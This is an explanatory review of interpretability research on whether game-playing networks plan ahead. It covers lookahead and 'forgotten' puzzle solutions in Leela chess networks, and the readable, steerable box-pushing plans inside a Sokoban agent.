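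The network found the complete solution in 54.7% of puzzles with an extra queen, a type of board excluded from its training, compared with 58.8% of ordinary puzzles. A lookup table could not do this. But the extra queen may play no part in the tactic, so the network could still have relied on a familiar pattern. A stronger test would use puzzles whose solution depends on the extra queen, or withhold a type of tactic from training instead of a type of board.

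The network followed the rules much more reliably than it found Stockfish's moves. All its illegal moves in the excluded puzzles involved pinned pieces, and it made only four errors in 342 positions with a pin. Agreement was low on the other boards partly because many good moves were available. A starting position has several reasonable moves, and a side with 15 knights probably has many ways to win, so a move that differs from Stockfish's is not necessarily a mistake.

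Chess960 arranges the back-rank pieces at random, which makes memorised openings useless. Mészáros and colleagues entered their network in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, where it came third of six in standard chess and fifth in Chess960. On Lichess, however, its ratings were about the same, at 1550 in standard chess and 1571 in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that its human opponents also rely on patterns and remembered openings, so the unfamiliar setup weakens them too, while Stockfish searches the same way in both games.

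In games against bots only, Ruoss and colleagues found a much larger drop in rating for their smallest network, from 2054 in standard chess to 1539 in Chess960. Both results are consistent with a network that loses more from unfamiliar positions than a search program does. But a network with some lookahead could lose as much if it relies on familiar patterns to choose which moves to consider and to judge the positions that result.

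The network did worst in Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing them all. It came last, behind every version of a Stockfish program adapted for the game, but still won 76 of its 250 games as Black, even though its training had never rewarded that goal. Capturing pieces is usually good in ordinary chess too, so the network could have won these games without working out the new objective.

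Probes on unfamiliar boards are harder to interpret. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) trained probes for six strategic concepts on standard positions and tested them on 240 positions from Chess960 games. Accuracy for well-placed knights fell from 83.6% to 72.4%. Lomasov and colleagues attribute such drops to memorised patterns, but a probe trained and tested only on Chess960 also reached just 72.5%. The concept may be harder to detect in those positions, or 40 examples per concept may be too few.

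Language models show a steeper decline. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) tested models released between 2023 and early 2026 on three sets of 500 positions. The first set contained well-known positions, the second contained positions reached by playing 20 random legal moves, and the third had pieces placed at random. On the third set, models with little or no written reasoning did no better than random legal play, and all the models made many more illegal moves. The score counts an illegal move as an immediate loss, and the random player never makes one, so a model's low score can reflect illegal moves as well as poor judgement.

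These were general-purpose models, so we can infer little about Leela from the result, but the same three sets could be used to test Leela's policy network. Pleiss and colleagues tested Leela only with MCTS switched on, so we don't know how much of its performance on random boards depends on the search.

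## Correct solutions that the network finds and then rejects

A network can contain the information that a move wins and still play a different move. Sandmann and colleagues found thousands of puzzles in which the correct move ranks first in an earlier layer of Leela's T82 network but not in the final output. They call these forgotten puzzles. Jenner and colleagues had examined only puzzles that T82 solves, so their study could not show what happens to lookahead when the network gets the answer wrong.

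### Reading a move choice from each layer

The discovery came from the logit lens, which applies a network's output step to activations from an earlier layer. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a twelve-layer language model reads A B C A B, and the lens might show the right continuation, C, entering the top 20 candidates at layer 6 and reaching first place at the last layer. In T82, the lens uses the activations on all 64 squares to give a probability for every legal move after each layer.

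T82 needs an adapted version because it rescales its activations after every attention and perceptron step. To read the policy after layer 5, for example, the researchers zero out everything that later attention heads and perceptrons would add, but keep the later rescaling. The policy head then receives numbers on roughly the scale it was trained on.

The policies from all the layers played each other in a tournament, with 200 openings for each pair, and also played other bots on Lichess.

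| Policy read after | Tournament rating | Lichess blitz rating |
|---|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 | 545 |
| Layer 0 | 609 | 631 |
| Layer 5 | 993 | 815 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 | 860 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 | 946 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 | 1205 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 | 1482 |
| Layer 14 (final output) | 2268 | 2099 |

The tournament rating climbs quickly up to layer 5 and slowly from there to layer 11. It then gains about 1,150 points over the last three layers, starting with layer 12, which contains the lookahead head L12H12.

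T82's ranking of moves has almost no correlation with its final ranking until about layer 12. In one puzzle that T82 solves, the winning knight sacrifice leads at layer 6, a check that loses the queen leads at layer 9, and a rook move leads at layer 12. The sacrifice regains the lead at layer 13 and finishes at 87.5%.

These readings need some care because, as Lincroft and colleagues point out, the lens shows what information is present at a layer, not what the network would output or what it uses. T82 never plays its layer-12 move, and its policy head was never trained to read layer 12. Still, the steady rise in playing strength is good evidence that the readings are meaningful. A decoder trained separately for each layer might read the activations better, but such decoders are usually trained to match the network's final output, which would penalise the disagreements that Sandmann and colleagues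 wanted to study.

### Forgotten puzzles

In one forgotten puzzle, Black can sacrifice the queen by capturing on f1. White recaptures, and a black rook mates on d1. The lens gives the sacrifice 88.3% after layer 12, 30.6% after layer 13 and 5.8% in the final output. T82's top-ranked move is instead a losing queen retreat to c8, which rises from less than 0.1% after layer 12 to 37.0% in the final output.

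To collect such cases, the researchers filtered the Lichess puzzles much as Jenner and colleagues had done. They counted a puzzle as forgotten if the correct first move is ranked highest after some earlier layer but not in the final output. T82 also had to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% after the earlier moves had been played, which shows that it can finish the combination. They found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, as well as 23,601 puzzles that T82 solves and that passed the same filter.

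Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% involve a sacrifice and 45.6% end in mate. The filter favours sacrifices, so their share is less informative than the moves T82 plays instead of the correct ones. The correct first move is a capture, a check or a sacrifice in 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, but T82 plays a quiet move instead in 68.3%.

Some of the replacements are reasonable. In one puzzle, the probability of a winning rook sacrifice falls from 88.0% after layer 10 to 12.1% in the output, behind two rook moves that Stockfish evaluates as about equal. In another, T82 captures on a7 instead of playing a queen sacrifice that leads to mate, so a general bias toward quiet moves can't explain every case.

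T82's value output seems to contradict its choice. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, it rates the position after the right move above the position after the move that T82 prefers. But this comparison takes two further forward passes, each on a board where somebody has already played the move. On the puzzle position itself, the value output sees no win either:

| Average value output | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
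|---|---|---|
| Chance of a win in the puzzle position | 21.6% | 63.0% |
| Chance of a draw | 42.1% | 21.6% |
| Chance of a loss | 36.3% | 15.4% |
| Chance of a win after the right move | 75.6% | 88.6% |

The value output largely reflects the moves that the policy is likely to play. Sandmann and colleagues averaged the winning chances after every legal move, weighting each by the move's probability. For forgotten puzzles, this gave 23.0%, close to the direct estimate of 21.6%. More than half of the 23.0% comes from the correct move, which still has a probability of 16.9% on average.

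This weakens p.b.'s argument that Leela's low winning estimates on composed problems show that it had not worked out the mate. If the estimate averages over all the moves the policy might play, it can be low even when the network has information about the winning line. But a completed calculation would have established that the position is won, and T82 clearly has not established this.

### Lookahead in the forgotten puzzles

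The lens alone doesn't show that lookahead put the right move in the lead. Policies from the early layers tend to favour captures, and the queen sacrifice on f1 is a capture. It already has 45.7% probability after layer 0, before the network could have computed much about the mate. The top move also changes often between layers, so a move has many chances to lead at some layer by luck. The right move still leads after layer 13 in 43.7% of the forgotten puzzles and loses the lead earlier in the rest.

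Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the three tests that Jenner and colleagues had used on solved puzzles: patching, cutting a connection in L12H12, and probing.

Patching was possible on 5,597 of the forgotten puzzles. Patching the 3rd-move square again had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers, up to about layer 11. The researchers counted lookahead as present in a puzzle if patching this square lowered the log-odds of the right move more than 95% of patches to random squares did. By this standard, 85.9% of the puzzles showed lookahead.

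Cutting the connection from the 3rd-move square to the 1st-move square in attention head L12H12 lowered the log-odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the forgotten puzzles, as it had in solved puzzles. In the queen sacrifice, the cut reduced the probability of the right move from 5.8% to 1.0%.

Probes identified the 3rd move with up to 79% accuracy on the forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Probes on a network with random weights also did worse on these puzzles, so some of the gap probably comes from the positions themselves. The researchers had to give the probe the correct 1st-move square, because T82 does not choose that move.

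These results show that T82 represents the winning continuation and that this information supports the probability left on the right move. They don't show whether the right move led in an earlier layer because of this information, which a further experiment tests more directly. The researchers took the 2,068 puzzles in which lookahead was present and the right move led after layer 13, cut the L12H12 connection, and read the policy after layer 13 again. The right move lost its lead in 29.9% of the puzzles, compared with 5.8% when the researchers cut the strongest other connection in the same head.

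Another head, L13H3, partly makes up for the loss of L12H12. Cutting the same connection in both heads removed the lead in 44.4% of the puzzles, compared with 7.5% for the strongest other connections. Both percentages are lower bounds, because information about the 3rd move may reach the 1st-move square by other routes. So the earlier solution depends on lookahead in a large share of these puzzles. In the rest, the network could have ranked the right move first by using a rule of thumb such as "consider captures".

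### A late preference for safe play

Sandmann and colleagues propose that T82's late layers favour safe play, which means protecting one's own king and limiting the opponent's threats. Giving up a queen is a blunder in most positions, so a network that rates such moves lower will usually be right, except in the unusual positions that make good puzzles. Lin and colleagues suggested a similar cause to explain why the newer BT4 network ranked a mate in one below a pawn capture.

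To measure caution, they used Stockfish 8, a version from 2016 that scores positions with terms that people wrote by hand. Some terms cover the safety of each king, and others cover the threats that each side is making. For a term c and layer l, they calculated

preference_l(c) = Σ_m π_l(m) × [c(s_m) − c(s)],

where π_l(m) is the probability that the lens gives to move m after layer l, s is the current position and s_m is the position after m. Suppose a layer gives 70% to a move that improves king safety by 20 points and 30% to a move that worsens it by 40. Its preference for king safety is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 40 = +2.

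Across 10,000 positions from games between engines, the early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. From about layer 11, the preference shifted towards moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. Many solutions disappear in the same layers, but that alone does not show that one change causes the other.

The researchers then used steering to test for a causal effect. For each term and layer, they calculated which small change in the activations would most increase the final policy's preference for that term. Averaging over the 10,000 positions and all 64 squares gave one direction, v, of 768 numbers. They changed the activations h on every square to

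h′ = h + α × n × v,

where n is the average length of the activations at that layer and α is the strength. A negative α makes the policy care less about the term.

The best setting reduced T82's sensitivity to the opponent's threats at layer 13, with α = −0.5. This is a large change because it subtracts a vector half as long as the average activation. On the 10,000 general puzzles that Ruoss and colleagues had used, the share solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. The researchers chose the strength on one half of the puzzles and measured the result on the other half, over 200 random splits, so a lucky choice of setting doesn't explain the gain. At the best strength, T82 solved 519 puzzles that it had missed before and no longer solved 129 others.

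The same setting recovered 71.7% of the 8,595 forgotten puzzles that were not among those 10,000. Steering in random directions did much worse. When the researchers used each split to select from all of Stockfish's terms, layers and strengths, the selected term was always one of the four for king safety and threats.

Steering might simply make T82 favour captures and checks, which are often right in puzzles regardless of the danger. Terms that track such moves more closely tended to steer better, with a correlation of 0.45, but three of the four safety terms worked better than this relation predicts. Part of the effect may therefore come from the type of move, and part seems specific to caution.

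Steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved without it. The published percentages imply that these solutions make up roughly 240 of the 519 gains. Steering T82 toward bolder play therefore does more than restore solutions it had already found, so the 71.7% should not be read as the share of puzzles in which a preference for safe moves overrode a solution the network had already computed. Steering the network while cutting the L12H12 connection would better test whether the recovered moves come from lookahead. If they do, far fewer of them should reappear.

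Another result supports the idea of a late override. Steering towards attacks on the enemy king at layer 2 worked almost as well, raising the solve rate to 92.1%. In the 240 forgotten puzzles this recovered, the probability of the right move stayed close to its unsteered values through the intermediate layers, and about three quarters of the gain in log-odds appeared only in the final layer. So even this early change seems to work mainly by weakening the final layer's effect.

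How T82's weights produce the caution is still unknown. In 62.8% of the 7,901 forgotten puzzles in an earlier version of the study, the right move still led after the last attention step, so only the final layer's perceptron could have displaced it. The Stockfish terms are human-made stand-ins that look one move ahead, and T82 may represent caution in some other way.

### The training target on failed puzzles

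T82 learned to match the share of visits that each move receives in a search. If the search also avoided these sacrifices, the network would be correctly copying faulty labels. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by running the search on every puzzle with the settings used to generate T82's training data.

| Measure | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Average weight of the right move in the search target | 93.1% | 95.3% |
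| Median probability of the right move after layer 13 | 26.2% | 46.9% |
| Median probability in the final output | 15.9% | 79.5% |
| Average loss after layer 13 | 1.72 | 1.03 |
| Average loss of the final output | 2.22 | 0.52 |

The target puts 93.1% of its weight on the right move in forgotten puzzles, and the right move has the most visits in 99.4% of them. Training on these positions would have pushed T82 strongly towards the solution. The test used T82 to guide the search, whereas an earlier model guided the searches that produced T82's real labels, so those labels might have differed somewhat. But because the target favors the right move so heavily, it is unlikely that T82 learned to decline the sacrifices from labels that declined them.

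Sandmann and colleagues conclude that the fault lies in the network and not in its training objective. They are right about the label for each position, but training lowers the average loss over all positions, and these positions most likely never occurred in the data. The last layer raises the loss by about 0.5 on forgotten puzzles and lowers it by about 0.5 on solved ones. Some of this contrast arises because the researchers sorted the puzzles by whether the final output was right. Still, there are almost three times as many solved puzzles as forgotten ones, and the last layer adds about 600 points to T82's tournament rating. A cautious correction can therefore easily be worth learning even if the network then misses a few brilliant sacrifices.

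The full engine recovers most of the forgotten solutions through search. With a budget of 8 positions per search, it finds the right move in 53.7% of the forgotten puzzles. With 128 it finds 92.0%, and with 2,048 it finds 99.1%. When the search uses the policy from layer 13 instead of the last layer's, it finds 75.3% with a budget of 8, so the last layer increases the amount of search needed to find these solutions.

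### From a mechanism to a prediction of behaviour

The patching and probing results on forgotten puzzles look much like those on solved ones, yet T82 plays the wrong move in every forgotten puzzle. Someone who knew only that T82 represents the mate on d1, and that this information raises the probability of the queen sacrifice, would probably predict that T82 plays it. To predict the choice, they would also have to measure everything that lowers the move's probability. Tests that look only for a mechanism can therefore overestimate how much it determines the move. A wrong move also doesn't show that the network lacks the relevant information, so tests that score only the final move can underestimate what the network computes.

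The causal experiments cover a single network. Using only the lens, Sandmann and colleagues also found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks of various sizes, but they did not test whether lookahead or caution causes the forgetting in those networks.

Language models show similar reversals without lookahead. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked models with 2 to 9 billion weights how often a letter occurs in a word. The models did little better than guessing among three answers, even though probes found information about the letters in the early and middle layers. Perceptrons in the last two layers often lowered the score of the correct count.

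*In-Context Fixation* (2026) describes a small Llama model that classifies text after seeing examples with misleading labels. The lens shows the right answer leading in nearly every case at layers 9 to 11 and in none by layer 14. In the comparison condition, the share of cases where it leads also falls, to 49%, so the misleading labels can't account for the whole drop. Patching, which doesn't rely on the lens, confirmed that the later layers contribute to the difference between the two conditions.

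## Sokoban: plans that can be read and changed inside the agent

In the Leela experiments, researchers start from a future move they already know and look for its effects in the activations. In Sokoban, researchers can read a model-free agent's intended route for every box from its activations, and can often make the agent take a different route by changing those activations.

### An agent that improves with time to compute

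Guez and colleagues built the agent to find out whether a network could learn to plan without any part designed for planning. Some earlier networks copied the structure of a planning algorithm, such as a search tree, but the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) uses only standard parts. A ConvLSTM is a layer whose memory has the same layout as the board. At every update, each square's memory takes in information about the board and the memory of neighbouring squares, and learned gates determine how much of the old content stays. The main version, DRC(3,3), has three such layers and runs through all of them three times before each move; each run is called a tick. Because the memory persists between moves, the network can spread a long calculation over several moves.

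After a billion steps of training, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of unfamiliar levels. The agent from *Imagination-Augmented Agents*, which simulates possible futures with a learned model, solved 84% in the same setup, and a network shaped like a search tree solved 57%. But a residual network with no memory solved 96%, so strong play does not require the DRC's design.

The DRC trained on levels with four boxes, and its solve rate fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven. When it trained on just 10,000 levels, its solve rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels. The gap was 33.5 points for DRC(1,1), which has one layer and one tick per move.

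Guez and colleagues then stopped the trained agent from moving for up to ten steps at the start of a level, while the network kept processing the unchanged board. Later papers call these thinking steps. They improved performance by about 5% on levels that a simpler agent had failed ten times each. Guez and colleagues took this as a sign of planning, because extra time lets a search program examine more sequences of moves and find better ones but doesn't change the output of a table of stored responses. A recurrent network whose memory did not follow the layout of the board did not improve with the extra steps.

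### Walking in circles before the first push

Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own DRC(3,3) and confirmed the effect. Six thinking steps, in which the network repeatedly receives the first observation, raised the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7 percentage points. The agent solved 6.9% of all these levels only with the extra steps and 2.2% only without them. When it attempted the first group without the extra steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early.

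The agent also takes extra time without being made to. It sometimes walks in a small circle and returns to the same square without touching a box, even though it loses 0.1 points with every step. Most of these cycles begin in the first five steps of a level. The researchers tested whether the cycles serve as thinking time or are simply mistakes. Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start eliminated about 75% of the early cycles. When the researchers replaced a cycle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent still followed its original path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. They also retrained the agent with an option to stand still for a smaller penalty than moving, and standing still replaced many of the circular steps. Training can favour delay because one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

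These results show that some of the agent's decisions take several steps to compute, but they don't show what the agent computes. Within each layer, detailed information about a square reaches only nearby squares, so the information needs several updates to cross the board. Extra time would therefore also help an agent that applied a rule of thumb to distant objects, such as "don't fill the entrance to a corridor that has a box in it".

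Guez and colleagues asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly. How an agent chooses its moves still matters for predicting what it will do next, because a set of rules and a planning procedure might produce the same moves on every test level but different moves on an unfamiliar one.

### Two labels for every square

Bush and colleagues looked for the plan inside a DRC(3,3) agent that solves 97.3% of unfamiliar levels. They guessed that the agent would store its plan as facts about individual squares, since what happens on a square in Sokoban depends on the squares next to it. They gave every square two labels. The agent approach direction is the direction from which the agent will next enter the square. The box push direction is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square. Either label can also be "never".

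Consider an open area of three by three squares. The agent stands at the middle left, a box stands in the centre, and the target is at the top right. The quickest solution takes four moves. The agent steps right, which pushes the box to the middle right. It then walks down and right to get below the box, and steps up to push it onto the target. At the start, the squares have these labels:

| Square | Agent will next enter from | Agent will next push a box |
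|---|---|---|
| Centre | The left | Right |
| Bottom centre | Above | Never |
| Bottom right | The left | Never |
| Middle right | Below | Up |
| All others | Never | Never |

After the first move, both labels for the centre square change to "never", because the agent will not enter it or push a box off it again. A slower solution would push the box up first and then right. With that plan, the centre square's box label would be "up" at the start, so the labels distinguish the two plans before the agent moves.

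The labels don't include the order of the moves, and if the agent is going to cross a square twice, they record only the next crossing. They describe what the agent actually does, which may not be the best solution, so the researchers could assign them only after the agent had finished the level.

### Reading the plan

Each layer of the network stores 32 memory values for every square. The simplest probe reads the values for one square in one layer and predicts one of the two labels. It has one weight for each combination of memory value and the five possible answers, or 32 × 5 = 160 weights, so it has little capacity to compute a plan itself. Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 attempts at levels and tested them on 1,000 others.

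Most squares have the label "never", so a probe could usually be right by always giving that answer. The researchers therefore used the macro F1 score. For each label, F1 is high only if the probe finds most of the squares that have the label and is usually right when it predicts it. The macro score is the average over the five labels, and a perfect probe scores 1. These are the scores for the second layer, along with those for probes that read the board directly:

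| What the probe reads | Agent approach direction | Box push direction |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's memory for one square | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| The board at one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| The agent's memory for a 3 × 3 patch | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| The board in a 3 × 3 patch | 0.46 | 0.52 |

Widening the input to nine squares improves the board probes a lot but the memory probes only slightly, so the agent seems to store each square's label at that square. But the board probes are a lenient comparison because they use at most nine squares, while the agent's memory can contain information from the whole board. A stricter comparison would be a copy of the network with random weights, which Jenner and colleagues used for Leela.

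The researchers also tested whether the agent stores its plan as a list of actions, such as "left, left, up". They trained probes on a layer's entire memory to predict the agent's action one to ten steps later. With 10,240 weights, these probes did only a little better than probes on the raw board, so the agent seems to store its plan as a map rather than a list.

When the researchers draw the decoded labels as arrows on the board, the arrows tend to form connected paths from boxes to targets. Some maps have errors, such as a missing arrow. These errors are more common in the agent's path than in the boxes' routes, and later steps usually correct them. Bush and colleagues suspect that the agent mainly works out where the boxes should go and then fits its own movements around them.

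Taufeeque and colleagues trained similar probes on hard levels, which a strong agent had failed to solve, and could predict box pushes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. They excluded the first five steps of each level, when the plan is still forming.

### Plans that improve and plans that change

To watch a plan form, Bush and colleagues gave the agent five thinking steps at the start of each of 1,000 levels and applied the probes after each of the 15 ticks. The probes' scores rose over the ticks in all three layers. The labels are based on what the agent later does, so the decoded plan came closer to the agent's behaviour. Some of this rise might occur in any recurrent network, since the agent starts each level with no memory of it.

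A test with corridors connects the extra time more closely to distance. Each hand-made level has a target at the entrance to a corridor, with a box beside it, and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the nearby box onto the nearby target earns an immediate reward but blocks the corridor, so the agent must first push that box out of the way. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no thinking steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, two at 10 squares and three at 14.

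The decoded plans suggest why. In the longest corridors, the agent's planned path at first pushes the nearby box onto the nearby target, while another section of path grows backward from the far end. When this section reaches the entrance, the agent changes its planned first push, and the nearby box goes elsewhere. An agent using a rule of thumb about blocked corridors might also need more time in a longer corridor, but that would not explain why the path grows this way.

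In other examples, the agent changes a box's planned route. In one level, the first decoded plan pushes a box down a short corridor to the nearest target. This can't work, because the box would fill the corridor and stop the agent from reaching the side it has to push from. Over the next few ticks, the plan changes to a longer route that avoids the corridor. In another level, the plan at first sends two boxes to the same target. One of them can't reach any other target, so by the fifth tick the plan sends the other box elsewhere.

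Bush and colleagues also changed the board during play. When they added a wall across a planned route, the agent formed a new route around it in all five examples. When they removed a wall, opening a shorter route, the plan changed in three of five examples. They suggest that the agent may treat some routes as complete and stop working on them. They also took the agent off the board. The network still formed routes from boxes to targets, although in some cases these later disappeared.

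### Steering the agent onto a longer route

To steer the agent, Bush and colleagues marked squares with labels of their own choice. They added the probe's weights for a label to the agent's memory for the square:

h′ = h + w,

where h is the 32 memory values for the square and w is the probe's 32 weights for the label.

The researchers designed 25 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long path, and another 25 in which it could push one box along a short or a long route. Rotating and reflecting each level gave 200 of each type. Without intervention, the agent takes the short option. The researchers marked the squares along the short option as "never" at every step. They also marked the start of the long option with the direction that leads into it, and kept that mark until the agent had acted on it. An attempt succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the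 long option. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with random vectors of similar length.

| Layer | Agent's path: probe directions | Agent's path: random directions | Box route: probe directions | Box route: random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

After four steps, the decoded plans had also changed to show the long option, which suggests that the intervention changed the agent's plan and not just its next action.

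The comparison for the agent's path is weaker than the 98.8% suggests. The researchers used five sets of random directions, and at layer 3 the results varied so much (a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points) that at least one set must have diverted the agent often. Almost any disturbance along the short path might make the agent avoid it, and these levels have only one other route. Steering also worked less often when the researchers left out the "never" marks, especially for the agent's path. The box routes are therefore better evidence at layer 3. Their success rate is lower, but random directions rarely produced the same behaviour.

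A different set of 200 corridor levels provides a more demanding test. Without thinking steps, the agent blocks the corridor and solves none of them. In one version of the experiment, the researchers left the nearby box alone and only marked the entrance square as one the agent would step through into the corridor. When they did this at layer 2, the agent usually pushed the box out of the way and solved the level, as it does when it has more time to compute. Adding information about a later step thus changed an earlier action so that the later step became possible.

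Steering is harder in ordinary difficult levels. Taufeeque and colleagues changed the planned direction at one square in about 24,000 situations from the hard set. They used a more precise edit, which raised the probe's score for the new direction to a set value and reduced the scores for the other labels to zero. The agent pushed the box in the new direction in 49.3% of cases, but followed a change to its own path in only 7.1%. Many of the box failures occurred when the new push would have left the box stuck against a wall, so they also tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without an obvious dead end. By this measure, the rates were 82.5% for boxes and 20.7% for the agent's path.

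Two things probably explain much of the gap between the result for the agent's path and the 98.8% in the hand-made levels. The agent's path affects its next action only when it isn't pushing a box, but the hard-level test included steps on which it was pushing one. The probes also pick up memory values that merely correlate with the plan. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues directly edited the values that store the plan. This raised the success rate for the agent's path from 20.7% to 53.2%, but the rate for boxes only from 82.5% to 86.3%.

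### When readable plans appear in training

If the agent uses these maps to plan, the maps should develop during training alongside its ability to benefit from extra thinking time. Bush and colleagues saved a version of the agent after every million steps for the first 50 million. For each version, they trained new probes and counted how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels it solved with five thinking steps than without them. Versions with more readable plans benefited more from the extra time.

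Many abilities improve early in training, so this correlation alone doesn't show that the plans cause the benefit. A second, more specific correlation is that the versions whose decoded plans improved most during the thinking steps also tended to solve the most additional levels when given those steps.

Other results show a weaker link between having a readable plan and benefiting from extra thinking time. Taufeeque and colleagues trained their agent about eight times as long and found that the benefit of extra time on medium-difficulty levels slowly declined after about 200 million training steps. They suggest that the agent learned when to take extra time by itself. Bush and colleagues also trained a DRC(1,9), which has one layer and nine ticks per move. Its plans are readable and improve during thinking steps, but five thinking steps let it solve only 0.8% more medium-difficulty levels.

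### A network without memory and a different game

The DRC's memory follows the layout of the board, which suits it to storing plans as maps. To test whether an agent needs this memory to plan, Bush and colleagues trained a 24-block residual network without memory. Like Leela's network, it does all its computation for a move in one forward pass. Probes for box pushes became more accurate up to about the tenth block, and probes for the agent's path up to about the sixteenth. This order fits the idea that the network determines the box routes before its own path. Steering worked very well at the first block for both kinds of route, but required multiplying the probe's directions by four.

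Taufeeque and colleagues found readable box routes in their own residual network. This network has no memory between steps of the game, so it computes each plan from scratch. As a result, its plans did not improve from step to step. A network can therefore form a plan without memory, but memory lets an agent keep working on the plan across steps.

The evidence from Mini PacMan is much thinner. The agent eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it, and it can eat the ghosts for a short time after taking a pill. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) and at first found little sign that it represented the agent approach direction. They later found that probes could predict which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps, but they could not establish whether the agent also stores the direction of each visit. They suspect that the agent plans towards a pill or an edible ghost, however far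 away it is, and that the 16-step label only partly matches this. They report no steering experiments for this agent and call the results "very preliminary".

### Whether the agent evaluates its plans

Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. There is good evidence that the Sokoban agent forms plans. The box labels omit the order of the pushes, but Taufeeque and colleagues could also predict fairly well which box the agent would push next. The steering experiments are good evidence that the plans influence the agent's actions.

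The case for evaluation is the weakest. It rests mainly on examples of plans changing in hand-made levels, which don't show how often the agent drops a bad plan or how often it drops a good one. A plan might also change without any prediction of its consequences, for instance if two partial routes compete and the stronger one suppresses the other. The corridor interventions are the best causal evidence, because marking a later step made the agent avoid a push that would have prevented that step, but they cover only one type of conflict.

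Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a more explicit form of evaluation. They define search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the plan with the highest value. An agent that searches this way might store a separate value for each plan in its memory. Probes that read a whole layer reproduced the agent's overall value estimate almost perfectly, but the researchers think these probes may only have counted the squares on the agent's intended path. Probes on single squares did worse, and their readings showed no pattern matching the values of different plans. The researchers concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not search in this sense.

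Bush and colleagues, by contrast, say the agent's method resembles a search that works forward from boxes and backward from targets at the same time. The two groups disagree less than these descriptions suggest, because they set different standards. An agent that abandons a route when it runs into an obstacle has used a consequence of that route, even if it never scores the route or compares it with another complete plan. That would meet a modest version of the evaluation condition.

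Whatever evaluation the agent performs can fail in simple situations. In one level, Taufeeque and colleagues saw it push a box onto a target, push it off to make room for a second box, and then repeat this with the boxes' roles swapped. It continued indefinitely, although the plan could never fill both targets. They report that such cases are rare.

Existing methods would allow a larger test of whether the agent evaluates its plans. A program could take the decoded box routes at every tick, play them out under the rules of the game and record which ones lead to a dead end. If the agent evaluates its plans, it should abandon those routes much more often than equally long routes that work.

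## Sokoban: how the network builds and prunes a plan

Probes can decode the Sokoban agent's planned routes, but they don't show how the network produces a route or why it drops one. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues traced much of this process through the weights. They studied the DRC(3,3) agent, with about 1.29 million weights, from *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*.

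The network starts routes next to the boxes and the targets and lengthens them from both ends. Obstacles put negative values on a route, and these values spread along the route and erase it. Where two directions compete for the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

### Path channels

Each of the network's three layers stores 32 values per square. A channel is one of those values taken across the whole board, like a map with one number per square. Bush and colleagues used probes that combined all 32 channels of a layer to read a direction. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels one by one and found that many have a clear meaning on their own. In one channel, for example, a strong value on a square means that the agent will push a box right from that square.

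| Group | Channels | What a strong value on a square means |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | The agent will push a box from here in the channel's direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | The agent will move from here in the channel's direction |
| Combined path | 29 | A mixture of two or more directions |
| Next action | 8 | The move the agent is about to make |
| Entity | 8 | Usually a target, sometimes a box or the agent |
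| Unlabelled | 21 | No clear pattern |

The first three groups make up the 59 path channels, which together hold the plan. Some use negative values instead of positive ones, and many are shifted by a square or two relative to the board. The researchers corrected for the shifts.

Short-term path channels predict moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and long-term path channels predict those about 10 to 50 steps ahead. Having both kinds lets the network plan two different pushes from the same square. Suppose the agent is about to push one box right from a square and will later push another box down from it. The short-term right channel is active there and suppresses the short-term down channel, while a long-term down channel stores the later push. After the first push, the suppression ends and the long-term down channel passes its value to the short-term down channel. Bush and colleagues' labels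 leave out the second push.

The researchers had named the channels by eye, so they checked the names with a regression. Facts about the current board predicted the values in the box channels poorly, with an average correlation of 0.21. Adding the agent's later moves raised the correlation to 0.66 for the box channels, and from 0.13 to 0.51 for the agent channels.

To test whether path channels store the plan, the researchers set the stored values in a group of channels to zero and recomputed them from a single observation of the board, which removed what the channels had carried over from earlier steps. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Because the difference could be due to the number of channels erased, they also erased 37 randomly chosen path channels. This cut the solve rate by 41.3%,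 about four times as much as erasing the 37 other channels.

The other channels may still be important, because the experiment only shows which channels the network relies on to store its plan. A channel that marks the targets, for example, can recover its contents from the board immediately, so losing its stored values does little harm.

For steering boxes, the channels are barely better than probes (86.3% against 82.5%), and the margins of error overlap. The channels are more useful for explaining the network, because researchers can look up the weights that connect one channel to another.

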